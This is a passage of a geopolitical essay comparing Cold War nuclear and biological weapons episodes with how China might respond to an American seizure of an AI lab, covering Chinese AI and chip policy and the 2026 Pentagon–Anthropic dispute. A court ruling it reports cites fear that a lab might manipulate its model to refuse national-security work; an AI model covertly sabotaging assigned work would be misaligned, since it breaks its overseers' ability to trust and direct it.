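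Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the strongest case against an attack. He argued in 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could strike China far more heavily than China could strike back. He wrote that even Chinese intercontinental missiles would not remove this "basic asymmetry", according to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). He expected a nuclear-armed China to remain cautious, though its neighbours might become more willing to accommodate it.

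In April 1964 Robert Johnson examined the possible attacks. An American air raid would take too many sorties to destroy the targets completely, Taiwan's air force could not do the job, and there were no suitable agents inside China. A team of 100 parachuted saboteurs could cause great damage but could not wreck a whole facility. Any attack might miss plants that the Americans had not found, and even a successful one would delay China's program by perhaps four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

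The Diplomat's title overstates the study's influence. Secretary of State Dean Rusk liked the study, but the CIA and the Pentagon continued planning for an attack after he had read it. By late summer 1964, President Lyndon Johnson faced an election and wanted to avoid a direct confrontation, and Moscow still would not cooperate. Burr and Richelson conclude that he tacitly decided to accept the Chinese bomb.

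Chinese leaders took the danger of an attack seriously. Five days before the first test, Zhou asked the General Staff to coordinate air defence. In May 1965 he told military officials that the United States might launch a massive strike and that the Soviet Union might join it, but that "the more prepared we are, the more they will back off". Khrushchev had earlier refused when Harriman raised much the same idea of Soviet participation.

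### The whole-nation model for chips and AI

China calls this way of working the whole-nation system, in which the state picks a goal and makes ministries, universities and factories serve it. President Xi Jinping's government promotes a "new" version that also relies on markets and companies. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Xi had urged officials to use a "whole-of-nation" approach to break bottlenecks in China's technology industry. Official guidance translated by the consultancy SinoInsider (2026) recommended the system to speed up breakthroughs in "future industries".

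The old chain of command is still recognizable. Xi and the Central Committee set the goals and name the key missions, which include AI and chips, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *How Xi’s ‘New National System’ Centralizes Innovation to Counter Tech Containment*. The precedent is especially attractive while the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, because the Soviet withdrawal of 1960 seems to show that a foreign power's refusal to share technology can only make China more determined. But China had received five years of Soviet help before that refusal, and engineers who have never had access to the best chipmaking machines start at a greater disadvantage.

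Private ownership also makes the model harder to apply. In 1961 the Central Committee could take a digging team from the coal ministry because the state ran both the ministry and the nuclear industry. Zhou could get much of what he wanted with an order. But DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, is a private company. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi’s ‘New National System’* describes such firms as "quasi-private", because they must follow state priorities if they want state support. RAND, an American research organization, counts 18 policy instruments through which the party-state now directs money, companies and local governments.

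China could mine its own uranium for the bomb, and it eventually replaced the equipment Moscow had failed to deliver. Advanced chips depend on machines, materials and software from many foreign suppliers, whose products keep improving while Chinese firms try to copy them. A crude bomb can still deter an attack, but a chip several years out of date is much less useful to a company training AI models.

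An AI programme would also lack a single device to build. The scientists on project 596 knew that an atomic bomb was possible, had learned its principles from Soviet lecturers, and could tell from one explosion whether they had succeeded. AI has no equivalent test, because a model that leads the world one year may be ordinary the next. If Beijing answered an American seizure with a programme like project 596, it would probably need narrower targets, such as a chipmaking machine or a very large data centre. The first signs might resemble those of the July 1961 order, with engineers moving to new employers and factories suddenly putting one customer first.

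## The American renunciation of biological weapons and why Moscow disbelieved it

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without waiting for other countries to do the same. Within a few years the Soviet Union was building the largest such programme in history, and the KGB was telling the scientists who worked on it that the Americans had never stopped.

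### What Nixon stopped

The American programme began in 1943 and was centred at Fort Detrick in Maryland. By the late 1960s its scientists were studying 22 microorganisms and looking into genetic engineering, according to *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999). The book is the memoir of Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the Soviet programme who moved to the United States in 1992.

Nixon limited American biological work to defensive measures such as immunization, and about 2,200 researchers and technicians lost their jobs. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969), he said that nobody had properly reviewed the policy for more than 15 years. The classified order behind the announcement, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (reproduced by the State Department), kept chemical weapons for deterrence and retaliation.

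American officials explained the decision by saying that biological weapons lacked military usefulness. But Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had argued for the ban, told PBS's *Plague War* it was a myth that Nixon's advisers thought the weapons ineffective. He said they had told Nixon that such weapons could destroy whole countries. The United States could already do that with nuclear weapons, so it had no reason to pioneer another method for others to copy. A Soviet general might lose interest in germ weapons after hearing the official explanation, but want them more after hearing Meselson's.

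The halt was real and quite public. Between 1970 and 1972 the United States destroyed its biological agents and munitions while American and foreign reporters watched. Most of Fort Detrick's buildings went to the National Cancer Institute, and the Food and Drug Administration took over the production site at Pine Bluff, Arkansas.

### A treaty without inspectors

Britain proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons worldwide. The Soviet Union opposed it at first but changed its position in 1971. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg's 2014 testimony to Congress, explains that the final American-Soviet text left out two parts of the British draft, a ban on research and a system of on-site verification. Inspection had been an obstacle to agreement in the 1946 talks on the atomic bomb, and this time the two governments dropped it. Countries signed the Biological Weapons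 Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

By the time Moscow signed the treaty, it had already decided to break it. Leitenberg dates the Central Committee's approval of a massive expansion of the biological weapons program to the end of 1971. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a top-secret 1971 edict that ordered the creation of Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug and biotechnology enterprise but answered to the military. Further decrees followed in 1973, 1981 and 1985. The program aimed to use genetic engineering to make germs deadlier or harder to treat, for example by making plague bacteria resistant to common antibiotics.

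*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's 2012 history, puts the programme's staff at 65,000, roughly 30 times the number of Americans who had lost their jobs after the US renunciation. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities across Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, while Alibek counts more than 40 in Biopreparat alone. At least seven or eight plants were ready to start making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

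### What Soviet officials believed

Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed former scientists from the secret laboratories, who all remembered compulsory KGB briefings. The speakers said that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union therefore had to as well. Some scientists thought this was crude propaganda.

"We didn't believe a word of Nixon's announcement," Alibek writes. He and his colleagues noticed that a small army medical unit at Fort Detrick, supposedly working on defence, grew every year and employed former weapons scientists. They also read American press reports and congressional hearings in which prominent Americans said that offensive work continued. Biopreparat hid weapons work behind medical research, so they assumed that the American unit did the same.

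Alibek is a better witness to what scientists believed later than to why Soviet leaders acted in 1971. He was about 19 when Nixon made his announcement, and he joined Biopreparat in the mid-1970s, when its staff were already expected to accept the KGB's version.

In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a group of four on a tour of former weapons buildings that were supposed to become cancer laboratories. Almost three years after Nixon's announcement, the conversion had hardly begun, and the visitors saw the building much as the army had left it. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. But his government had approved the expansion of its own biological weapons program months earlier, so a better tour could at most have given it a reason to reverse that decision.

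A more thorough inspection in December 1991 still did not settle the matter. Before Alibek's delegation left Moscow, military intelligence officers showed it satellite photographs of a round building at Fort Detrick that they thought was a test chamber. The building held a heap of grey powder, which a Soviet colonel tasted and found to be salt for icy roads. Another member of the group climbed on a laboratory bench and began removing ceiling tiles.

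At Dugway, a proving ground in Utah, the Soviet inspectors found rusty doors and no animals. At Pine Bluff, Alibek picked up a dusty notebook dated 1973. One scientist concluded that the Americans were doing nothing, but a colonel called the trip "eyewash". Alibek increasingly doubted the KGB's story but still thought his hosts might be very good at hiding evidence. The head of Biopreparat had told a member of the group to come back with proof of American weapons work, which gave the inspectors little incentive to report that they had found none.

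The most senior officials may never have believed the story. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of the KGB and military intelligence saw the raw reports and must have known that the American programme had ended, but did not necessarily tell the people below them. Alibek eventually came to largely agree. In a passage quoted by The New York Review of Books, he writes that he and his colleagues were "victims of our own gullibility". Russia still keeps the records of the decision secret, so we do not know what the political leader, Leonid Brezhnev, believed.

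### A false message from the American side

Part of the US government was meanwhile giving Moscow false evidence that Nixon was lying. Since 1965 the FBI and the US Army had fed Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological research to mislead Soviet scientists. After Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, they used a double agent to report that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

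*Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) names Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general who worked for the Americans, as one of the channels for the false reports. A report from such a source could easily outweigh a president's speech, because intelligence services expect governments to lie in public and tell the truth in secret. Beria had mistaken a genuine British report for a plant in 1941, and this time the Soviets could believe a planted one. Stopping the messages did not correct those already sent, and Washington could hardly tell Moscow they were false without exposing its agent.

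The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the operation "a horrendous mistake" and think it may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. But Leitenberg concludes that it did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. He reached this view after interviewing Soviet officials and senior scientists from the programme.

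The known Central Committee papers never mention the operation, but that doesn't settle the question because they date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision. The interviews are more useful, because officials who had broken a treaty would have found the American messages a very convenient excuse, and they apparently didn't use it. Soviet intelligence also never found a site where the supposed secret programme could have been operating.

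### Would Moscow have expanded anyway?

The Soviet Union would probably have had a biological weapons programme even without the American one, though perhaps not on the same scale. The Soviet programme began in 1928, when no other country had one, so it did not start as a response to the Americans. Soviet leaders certainly watched the American programme later. Garthoff found an index entry for a secret decree of August 1967 that, by his account, described the American chemical and biological programme as extensive and successful and called for Soviet preparations to match it. He could not obtain the decree itself.

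The decree doesn't seem to have helped much. By the late 1960s the Soviet biological programme had achieved so little that the military considered closing it. Many generals thought nuclear weapons made germ weapons unnecessary, and Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision may have strengthened their case. The American halt may therefore have briefly encouraged restraint in Moscow.

Two men with their own reasons for wanting a bigger programme worked against this. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money for Soviet genetics, which had fallen far behind the West's because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko. In 1970 or early 1971 Ovchinnikov reportedly wrote to the Central Committee that the new biology was vital to national defence. According to people who knew him, he said that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and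 you'll get full support", though the quotation may be apocryphal.

His military ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme and had to defend it against colleagues who thought it useless. According to Zilinskas, Smirnov probably argued that the Americans had merely moved the work from military laboratories to companies and universities. If so, every closure that reporters witnessed was as consistent with his account as with Nixon's.

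He could draw on American publications. In 1970 the lead article in a US Army journal for senior officers discussed weapons that would harm only some ethnic groups. In the Soviet Union such an article would almost always have had official approval, so Soviet readers were likely to assume that the American one did too.

The New York Review of Books gives a harsher explanation, that Moscow saw the treaty as an excellent chance to gain a monopoly. In support of this, Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that the Soviet Union needed Western credit and technology for a while but would "continue massive military programs" until it could take a more aggressive line. Many of the scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed also expected China to be the target, so the Soviet Union would have had a use for the weapons even if it had fully believed that the United States had stopped.

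Zilinskas calls distrust of Nixon's decision an important factor, but his final list of six reasons for the expansion does not clearly include it. The closest item is the scientists' claim that the Americans were doing similar work. Distrust seems to have mattered mostly as an argument that Ovchinnikov and Smirnov could use to persuade doubtful generals. If the generals had been able to verify the American halt, the two men might have lost that argument, and Smirnov would have found it harder to save a programme that many of his colleagues already wanted to close. Ovchinnikov would presumably still have looked for military money.

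Western officials also misjudged the Soviets. In a PBS interview, the British intelligence specialist Christopher Davis described a popular belief that the Russians wouldn't develop biological weapons because the Americans had given them up as useless. That belief became hard to sustain in 1989, when the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain and described the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, knew about the programme but repeatedly denied its existence to the American president and the British prime minister.

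### What a seized lab would have in common with Fort Detrick

The American laboratories were hard to judge partly because defensive and offensive work required much the same equipment and people. Scientists developing an anthrax vaccine, for example, need anthrax. If the government seized an AI lab to stop a dangerous model, it would probably want some of the staff to keep studying the model, and they would need its weights and many chips. A Chinese analyst would see the same data centre and some of the same researchers as before, as Alibek saw former weapons scientists in the medical unit at Fort Detrick.

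A government would find it even harder to prove that it had disarmed an AI lab. Reporters could watch soldiers destroy a stock of germs, although a small hidden sample would have been enough to grow more. Deleting a model's weights in front of witnesses would prove very little, because a hidden copy would work as well as the original without having to be regrown.

Secrecy would also be at least as great after a seizure. Nixon closed a military programme and gave its buildings to civilian institutes, as one would expect of a government really giving up a weapon, yet many Soviet scientists still disbelieved him. A seizure would instead put a lab under state control and probably silence its staff, so a suspicious rival would find a halt even harder to believe.

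The Biological Weapons Convention at least gave governments a common rule, though nobody could check whether they obeyed it. By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed on a dialogue about advanced AI but had no inspection system that would let Chinese officials into a seized American lab. If Washington announced a halt, China would therefore have only Washington's word for it unless the US government arranged some other proof.

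The American government might send Beijing conflicting messages. In 1969 the White House did not know that the FBI and the army were contradicting the president. After a seizure, diplomats might try to convince Beijing that the lab had stopped work, while an intelligence agency might want Beijing to think that the work was continuing, in order to deter an attack or waste Chinese money. Even without deliberate deception, the Pentagon could publish plans for military AI in the same week that the president announced a halt. Chinese officials would have to decide which part of the American government to believe, and those who wanted a larger programme of their own would prefer to believe that the American work was continuing.

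## State AI programmes and the answers they drew, from Japan in 1982 to the Genesis Mission

Governments have responded to each other's AI programmes before. In 1982 Japan's trade and industry ministry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge and understand ordinary language. It cost roughly $400 million. The project was largely civilian and quite open, and Japanese officials had described their plans to foreign researchers at a Tokyo conference in October 1981.

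Three other programmes began within about two years. Britain's Alvey Programme had a budget of £350 million over five years, £150 million of it from industry. DARPA, the American military research agency, spent about $1 billion on its Strategic Computing programme over a decade. ESPRIT, the European Community's programme, had a budget of about 1.5 billion European currency units for its first five years, half of it from companies.

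Fear of Japan probably mattered most in Britain, which sent a delegation to the Tokyo conference and set up the Alvey committee within months. In the United States, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a popular 1983 book that Japan might take over the computer industry. DARPA officials already wanted a large computing programme, and the challenge from Japan's civilian project helped them persuade Congress to fund it. The military systems they promised were a driverless vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. ESPRIT owed at least as much to European worries about IBM as to fear of Japan.

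Stalin had waited for a working bomb before he committed serious resources, but these governments committed money in response to an announcement, probably because the sums were small and their own computer industries were asking for help. The Japanese machines sold poorly, and the project wound down in 1992.

### The 2024 call for an AGI Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, proposed a much more warlike kind of programme. It wanted Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work. This was the first of the ten recommendations that the commissioners considered most important in their *2024 Report to Congress*, and all 12 commissioners voted for the report.

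Despite the name, the commissioners did not propose taking over any lab. USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the report's chapter on technology, lists two specific steps. Congress would authorise and fund multiyear government contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would also give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in American defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. China's nuclear ministry had a similar privilege in 1961. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, describes the rating as close to command-and-control power over any resources the race might require, and points out that the recommendation's few lines are the report's fullest account of the policy.

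The commissioners published little evidence that China was racing. Their chapter describes heavy Chinese investment in AI, interest in military uses and a wish to stop depending on foreign suppliers. It also concludes that the United States leads in AI models and total computing power, and that the United States and its partners have the advantage in advanced chips. The journalist Garrison Lovely reports in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the 793-page report contains only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States build it. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, nevertheless told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI".

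Lovely also found mistakes in the report that suggest a weak grasp of the subject. It refers several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and calls the company OpenAI a model. Its definition of AGI covers both systems that are only as good as people and systems that beat the best people at everything, so it would be hard to say when the programme had succeeded. Lovely compares the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States, before new intelligence showed that it had four.

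Lovely's criticism applies only to the public report. The commissioners also received classified briefings and could put what they learned into a classified annex, so they may have had evidence they couldn't publish. Chinese readers would not have seen that evidence, only a unanimous call for a race with almost no published reason for it.

The public Chinese response was dismissive. China Daily (2024), a state-run newspaper, mentioned the AI proposal alongside one to revoke China's normal trade status, and cited experts who thought the report made Washington seem weak and defensive. This coverage is weak evidence of what officials said in private, but they do not appear to have started a matching programme. In September 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, wrote in The Wire China that there were no signs of major Chinese investment in a Manhattan-style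 project for AGI. Beijing may have seen no need to answer a recommendation that Congress was free to ignore.

Some American supporters of a national programme worried about naming it after the Manhattan Project. Chessen and Martell (2025) argue in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that a secret military project could set off the militarized race that the United States wants to avoid. They doubt that the United States would win that race, because China can build power stations and other large infrastructure very quickly. They prefer the Apollo programme as a model because it was public and civilian. The Manhattan and Apollo programmes each cost about 0.4 per cent of American GDP a year, which would now be around $100 billion.

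The Apollo label might reassure Americans more than it would reassure Beijing. Apollo was a race against a rival superpower, and Chessen and Martell want their version to serve defence as well as civilian needs, so a Chinese planner would still have to consider how the US military could use the results. But the planner could inspect more of a public programme than of a secret one, and foreign scientists might be able to take part in some of the work.

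The writer Gwern, in a comment that Obsolete reprinted, was more worried about what would happen after an American success. Gwern cited the physicist Steve Hsu, who had met Chinese investors, researchers and officials and found them uninterested in an AI arms race and quietly confident that China could catch up a few years after anyone else's breakthrough. If the United States demonstrated an AGI, Gwern expected Xi to declare a national emergency and start a programme that might succeed within a year or so. Gwern could not find anyone with a plan for what the United States would do with its lead in that time.

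Similarly, Stalin gave the Soviet bomb project top priority only after Hiroshima, although Soviet intelligence had reported on the American project for years. This suggests that China's calm in 2024 about an American programme is a poor guide to how it would react to an American success.

### Genesis and the Chinese science network

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025. His order compared the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but the mission's purpose was to speed up science, and the order left the frontier labs in private hands. The Energy Department would build a platform on which AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, could use government supercomputers and decades of federal research data. The department had 60 days to identify 20 national challenges and 270 days to show that the platform worked. The priority areas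 included biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors.

On 23 December China launched an AI agent for scientific research on its National Supercomputing Network, or SCNet. A researcher makes a request in ordinary language, and the agent divides up the work, assigns computing power, runs simulations and writes a report. It supports nearly 100 kinds of scientific workflow. SCNet's operators say the agent does in about an hour what used to take a scientist a day.

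The dates in The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system*, a republished South China Morning Post story, cast doubt on its headline, which presents the agent as a way to "take on" Genesis.

| Date | Step | Country |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | SCNet begins | China |
| April 2024 | SCNet's platform formally opens in Tianjin | China |
| August 2025 | The "AI+" initiative calls for using AI to speed up scientific discovery | China |
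| November 2025 | Trump launches the Genesis Mission | United States |
| 23 December 2025 | SCNet launches its research agent | China |

China had been linking supercomputing centres and signing up users since 2024, and could not have connected more than 30 centres and signed up users at over a thousand institutions in one month. AI+ had already made research agents an obvious next step. Genesis could have affected the launch's date or publicity, and could have helped the network's managers get money for the next stage. The scientists quoted from the press conference talked about connecting scattered tools and changing how research is organized, and none of them mentioned Genesis.

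The story also calls Genesis "Washington's answer" to AI+, which is equally hard to support. The Energy Department had proposed a broadly similar programme, FASST, in 2024. Both countries already had supercomputers and scientific reasons for such programmes. Whether an observer would see an American response or a Chinese one depends on whether they start from AI+ in August or Genesis in November.

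A commentary on China-US Focus, a website run by a Hong Kong foundation, saw little threat in Genesis. It argued that the Manhattan Project succeeded because of particular historical conditions and that its methods don't suit AI. It said that getting agencies, national laboratories, universities and technology companies to share their core data would be very hard, and that the comparison with the bomb seemed "little more than a political rallying point". This view is closest to the formality reading, and it shows that a warlike name doesn't necessarily alarm observers abroad. They would have less reason for calm if Washington had taken command of the companies, because it could then order them to share their data.

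### Whether China is racing to AGI

The strongest published case that China is seeking AGI is probably the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*. It traces the goal to the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which called for research on mathematical models of general AI. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new institute for general AI under Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision expert who had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. In 2023 the city promised to explore "new paths toward AGI", and Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 to seize the initiative in AI. The AI+ document that August set milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

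On this view, it is a mistake to contrast an American race for AGI with a practical Chinese interest in applications. Useful products bring in money and public support, which help pay for frontier research, and that research leads to better products. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

Much of the evidence depends on the translation of one phrase. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Johanna Costigan notes that the Chinese term usually rendered as AGI can also mean "general-purpose" AI, a tool with many uses. The Jamestown Foundation acknowledges that Xi did not use the term in a 2018 speech that it treats as a blueprint for AGI. Some of the local programmes also look like ordinary industrial policy. Anhui, for example, offered subsidies to winners of an innovation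 competition who set up their projects in the province.

The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 partly supports both sides. It mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous plan, and refers to winning the "strategic initiative" in fierce international competition. Martin Chorzempa, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, finds it strikingly similar to the American AI Action Plan of 2025. But the Chinese plan calls only for exploring ways to develop general AI, and the government's work report for 2026 does not mention general AI at all. Costigan infers that officials consider it a worthwhile long-term goal for researchers but don't want the whole industry to chase it.

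Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, goes further. He told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve manufacturing, health care, science and government, and that AGI is not their goal (Chan 2026). In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, he describes Chinese companies as competing to make models cheaper to run, win users worldwide, and put AI into cars, phones and robots. He acknowledges that Wu and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, talk about AGI.

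Spending seems to support Chan. Alibaba planned to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. But low spending can also mean that a country lacks chips and capital, and Chan thinks both shortages have pushed Chinese companies towards efficiency. Current spending can also be a very poor guide to what a government will do next. The Soviet Union spent little on the bomb in 1944, but Stalin ordered a crash programme to build one in August 1945.

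Beijing's treatment of Nvidia's H200 chips is better evidence because Beijing had a choice. After Washington relaxed its controls to allow some sales, the Chinese government limited imports to protect its own chip industry. A government that expected AGI within a year or two, and thought the first country to build it would dominate the rest, would surely have bought every chip it could get. The decision makes more sense if Beijing expects a long competition in which dependence on American suppliers is the bigger danger. The decision doesn't rule out a later interest in AGI.

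Robots are harder to interpret. Chan treats China's emphasis on them as a sign that it is running a different race. But *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) reports that leading state-funded institutes are exploring another route to AGI through embodiment, which means giving AI a body or another way to interact with its surroundings. The same robot laboratory could therefore serve a factory programme or an AGI programme. Nobody has yet shown that the embodied route works.

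The Wire China article adds that most influential policy advisers in China see current AI as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* judges that China is not close to automating AI research, which many in San Francisco and Washington regard as the decisive step. A state behind on that step might be content to follow, or might be hiding how much it wants to catch up.

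Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign so far that China is racing, but they think Beijing may feel compelled to join a race if enough people come to believe there is one. Two of them had already argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that no such race was under way, although some people seemed to think it had started. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the idea of a race in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings, much as DARPA once used Japan.

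The evidence fits the view of Chan and Rendall's group better than the idea that China has an AGI crash programme. The Soviet government in 1945 and the Chinese government in 1961 took engineers, factories and transport from other uses, and nobody has shown that Beijing is doing this for AGI. The Jamestown account is still useful because it shows that the institutes, the plans and some of the ambition already exist. Xi could build on these if an American seizure convinced him that AGI was close.

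### The crash programme in chips

China does have something like a crash programme, but for semiconductors. Chan calls it "Manhattan Project-like" and says two sets of American actions drove it. The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from its Taiwanese chipmaker and stopped the Dutch company ASML from selling China its most advanced machines for printing circuits. The Biden administration then restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools in October 2022 and again in 2023.

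Before the US imposed export controls, Beijing already knew that it depended on foreign chips. China's two largest contract chipmakers were founded in the 1990s and in 2000, and a 2014 plan aimed for global leadership across the industry by 2030. The controls showed that Washington was willing to exploit the dependence. According to Chan, they shocked the party and the state, and self-sufficiency became a priority in everything from raw materials to finished chips. The new five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures".

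The results so far are substantial but uneven. Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese companies had 41 per cent. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the kind of machine that ASML is barred from selling to China, though Chan expects commercial use to be years away. He thinks the controls slowed Chinese AI in the short run and may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long run.

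Even without the controls, China would have tried to build its own chip industry, but probably more slowly and with more foreign parts. The controls are the clearest case since 2018 of an American action changing the scale of a Chinese technology programme. They took something away from China, and they seem to have had much more effect than the 2024 recommendation and Genesis, which promised to make the United States stronger.

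If Washington took over a lab and cut off its foreign customers, Beijing would see a stronger rival and lose whatever access Chinese users and companies still had to the lab's models. It might respond first by putting more money into chip factories.

### Manus and control over Chinese firms

Beijing has meanwhile tightened its control over some AI companies. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, which makes AI agents, for more than $2 billion. Manus's Chinese founders had started the business in China and moved it to Singapore earlier that year. The Chinese government reviewed the sale and blocked it in April 2026.

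The decision shows that Beijing is willing to override private owners to keep AI talent and technology out of American control, even after a company has left the country. But the decision is weak evidence of a race to AGI. Manus built its agents largely on other companies' models, so keeping it did little to help China train a better model. A veto over a sale also does not give the state shares, computers or authority over the staff.

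The United States reviews foreign purchases too. The 2024 commission that called for an AGI project also wanted Congress to bar China-based investors from the boards of American start-ups in strategic industries. Americans would probably describe that as protecting their technology, but they might mistake the Manus decision for a step towards nationalization. Chinese analysts could misread an American restriction in the same way.

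Beijing's motive for the veto is also unclear. A government worried about losing its best engineers had enough reason to block the sale of a well-known company to a large American one. The veto came after the Genesis Mission and during a long dispute over chips, but the timing doesn't show that either caused it.

Chinese policy has partly shifted in favour of private companies. A law of April 2025 promised them stronger protection. Ben Murphy of Georgetown University notes in the DigiChina collection that the five-year plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical methods and partners on state-funded projects. Another contributor, Charles Sun, argues that the state mostly makes its preferred choice the cheapest. The finance ministry has proposed a 20 per cent price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and some data centres that use Chinese chips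 have reportedly had their electricity costs cut by up to half. The developer Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips before the plan was final, because public-sector contracts increasingly required it.

A better sign of a state AGI programme would be an order that made rival companies pool their chips or staff. China's five-year plan already calls for a national network that can send computing work to whichever data centres have room. Kendra Schaefer, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explains it as a way to get more out of scarce hardware, which is probably right. The same network could also help Beijing concentrate computing power on a single project if it decided to.

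## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and what Beijing already assumed

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to requisition Anthropic's AI model. It did not carry out the threat, but as of December the dispute was still the closest the United States had come to seizing a frontier lab. Chinese commentators wrote about it at length, and many thought its lesson was obvious. If China's leaders agreed, an actual seizure might mostly confirm what they already believed.

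### The ultimatum of February 2026

Anthropic's Claude models were the first commercial large language models to enter classified American military networks, and in July 2025 the company won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Its terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Rosen notes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the Trump administration originally accepted those limits.

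In January 2026 the Pentagon changed course with a strategy memorandum that gave officials 180 days to put an "any lawful use" clause into contracts. The memorandum included the line "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how reliably an AI system does what people intend.

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5.01 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses of Claude. *Anthropic and the Trump Administration in Direct Confrontation* (Yao and Li, 2026) describes two punishments the Pentagon would consider if he refused. The Pentagon could label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and cut the company's ties with the federal government. Or it could invoke the Defense Production Act to requisition Claude and modify it for military use. That would have been a partial seizure,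 because the government would have taken control of the model but not ownership of the company.

The two threats are hard to reconcile, because a supply-chain label implies that Claude is too risky for the military to use, while a requisition implies that the military can't do without it.

Amodei refused on 26 February and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. About an hour before the deadline the next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain label and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Duffy calls this a power play aimed at destroying the company. Within hours the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, with the help of Anthropic's tools.

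OpenAI soon announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" clause and reportedly negotiated safeguards on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government could drop Anthropic because a rival lab was willing to take its place. It would have had a much stronger reason to requisition Claude if no one else could do the work.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic sued in California and Washington.

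In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures with a preliminary injunction on 26 March, then struck them down on 27 August. Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026) reported her finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for refusing the two military uses.

In the Washington case, by contrast, the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court ruled two to one on 25 September that the Pentagon could exclude Claude. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing national-security work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

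The judges applied different laws. *Anthropic诉特朗普政府受挫*, an article by 杨 in the Chinese financial press, explains that the law in the California case covers only adversaries who might sabotage or infiltrate government systems. The law in the Washington case, passed in 2018, defines supply-chain risk more broadly and doesn't require a bad motive. The appeals court could therefore accept that Anthropic meant no harm and still rule against it.

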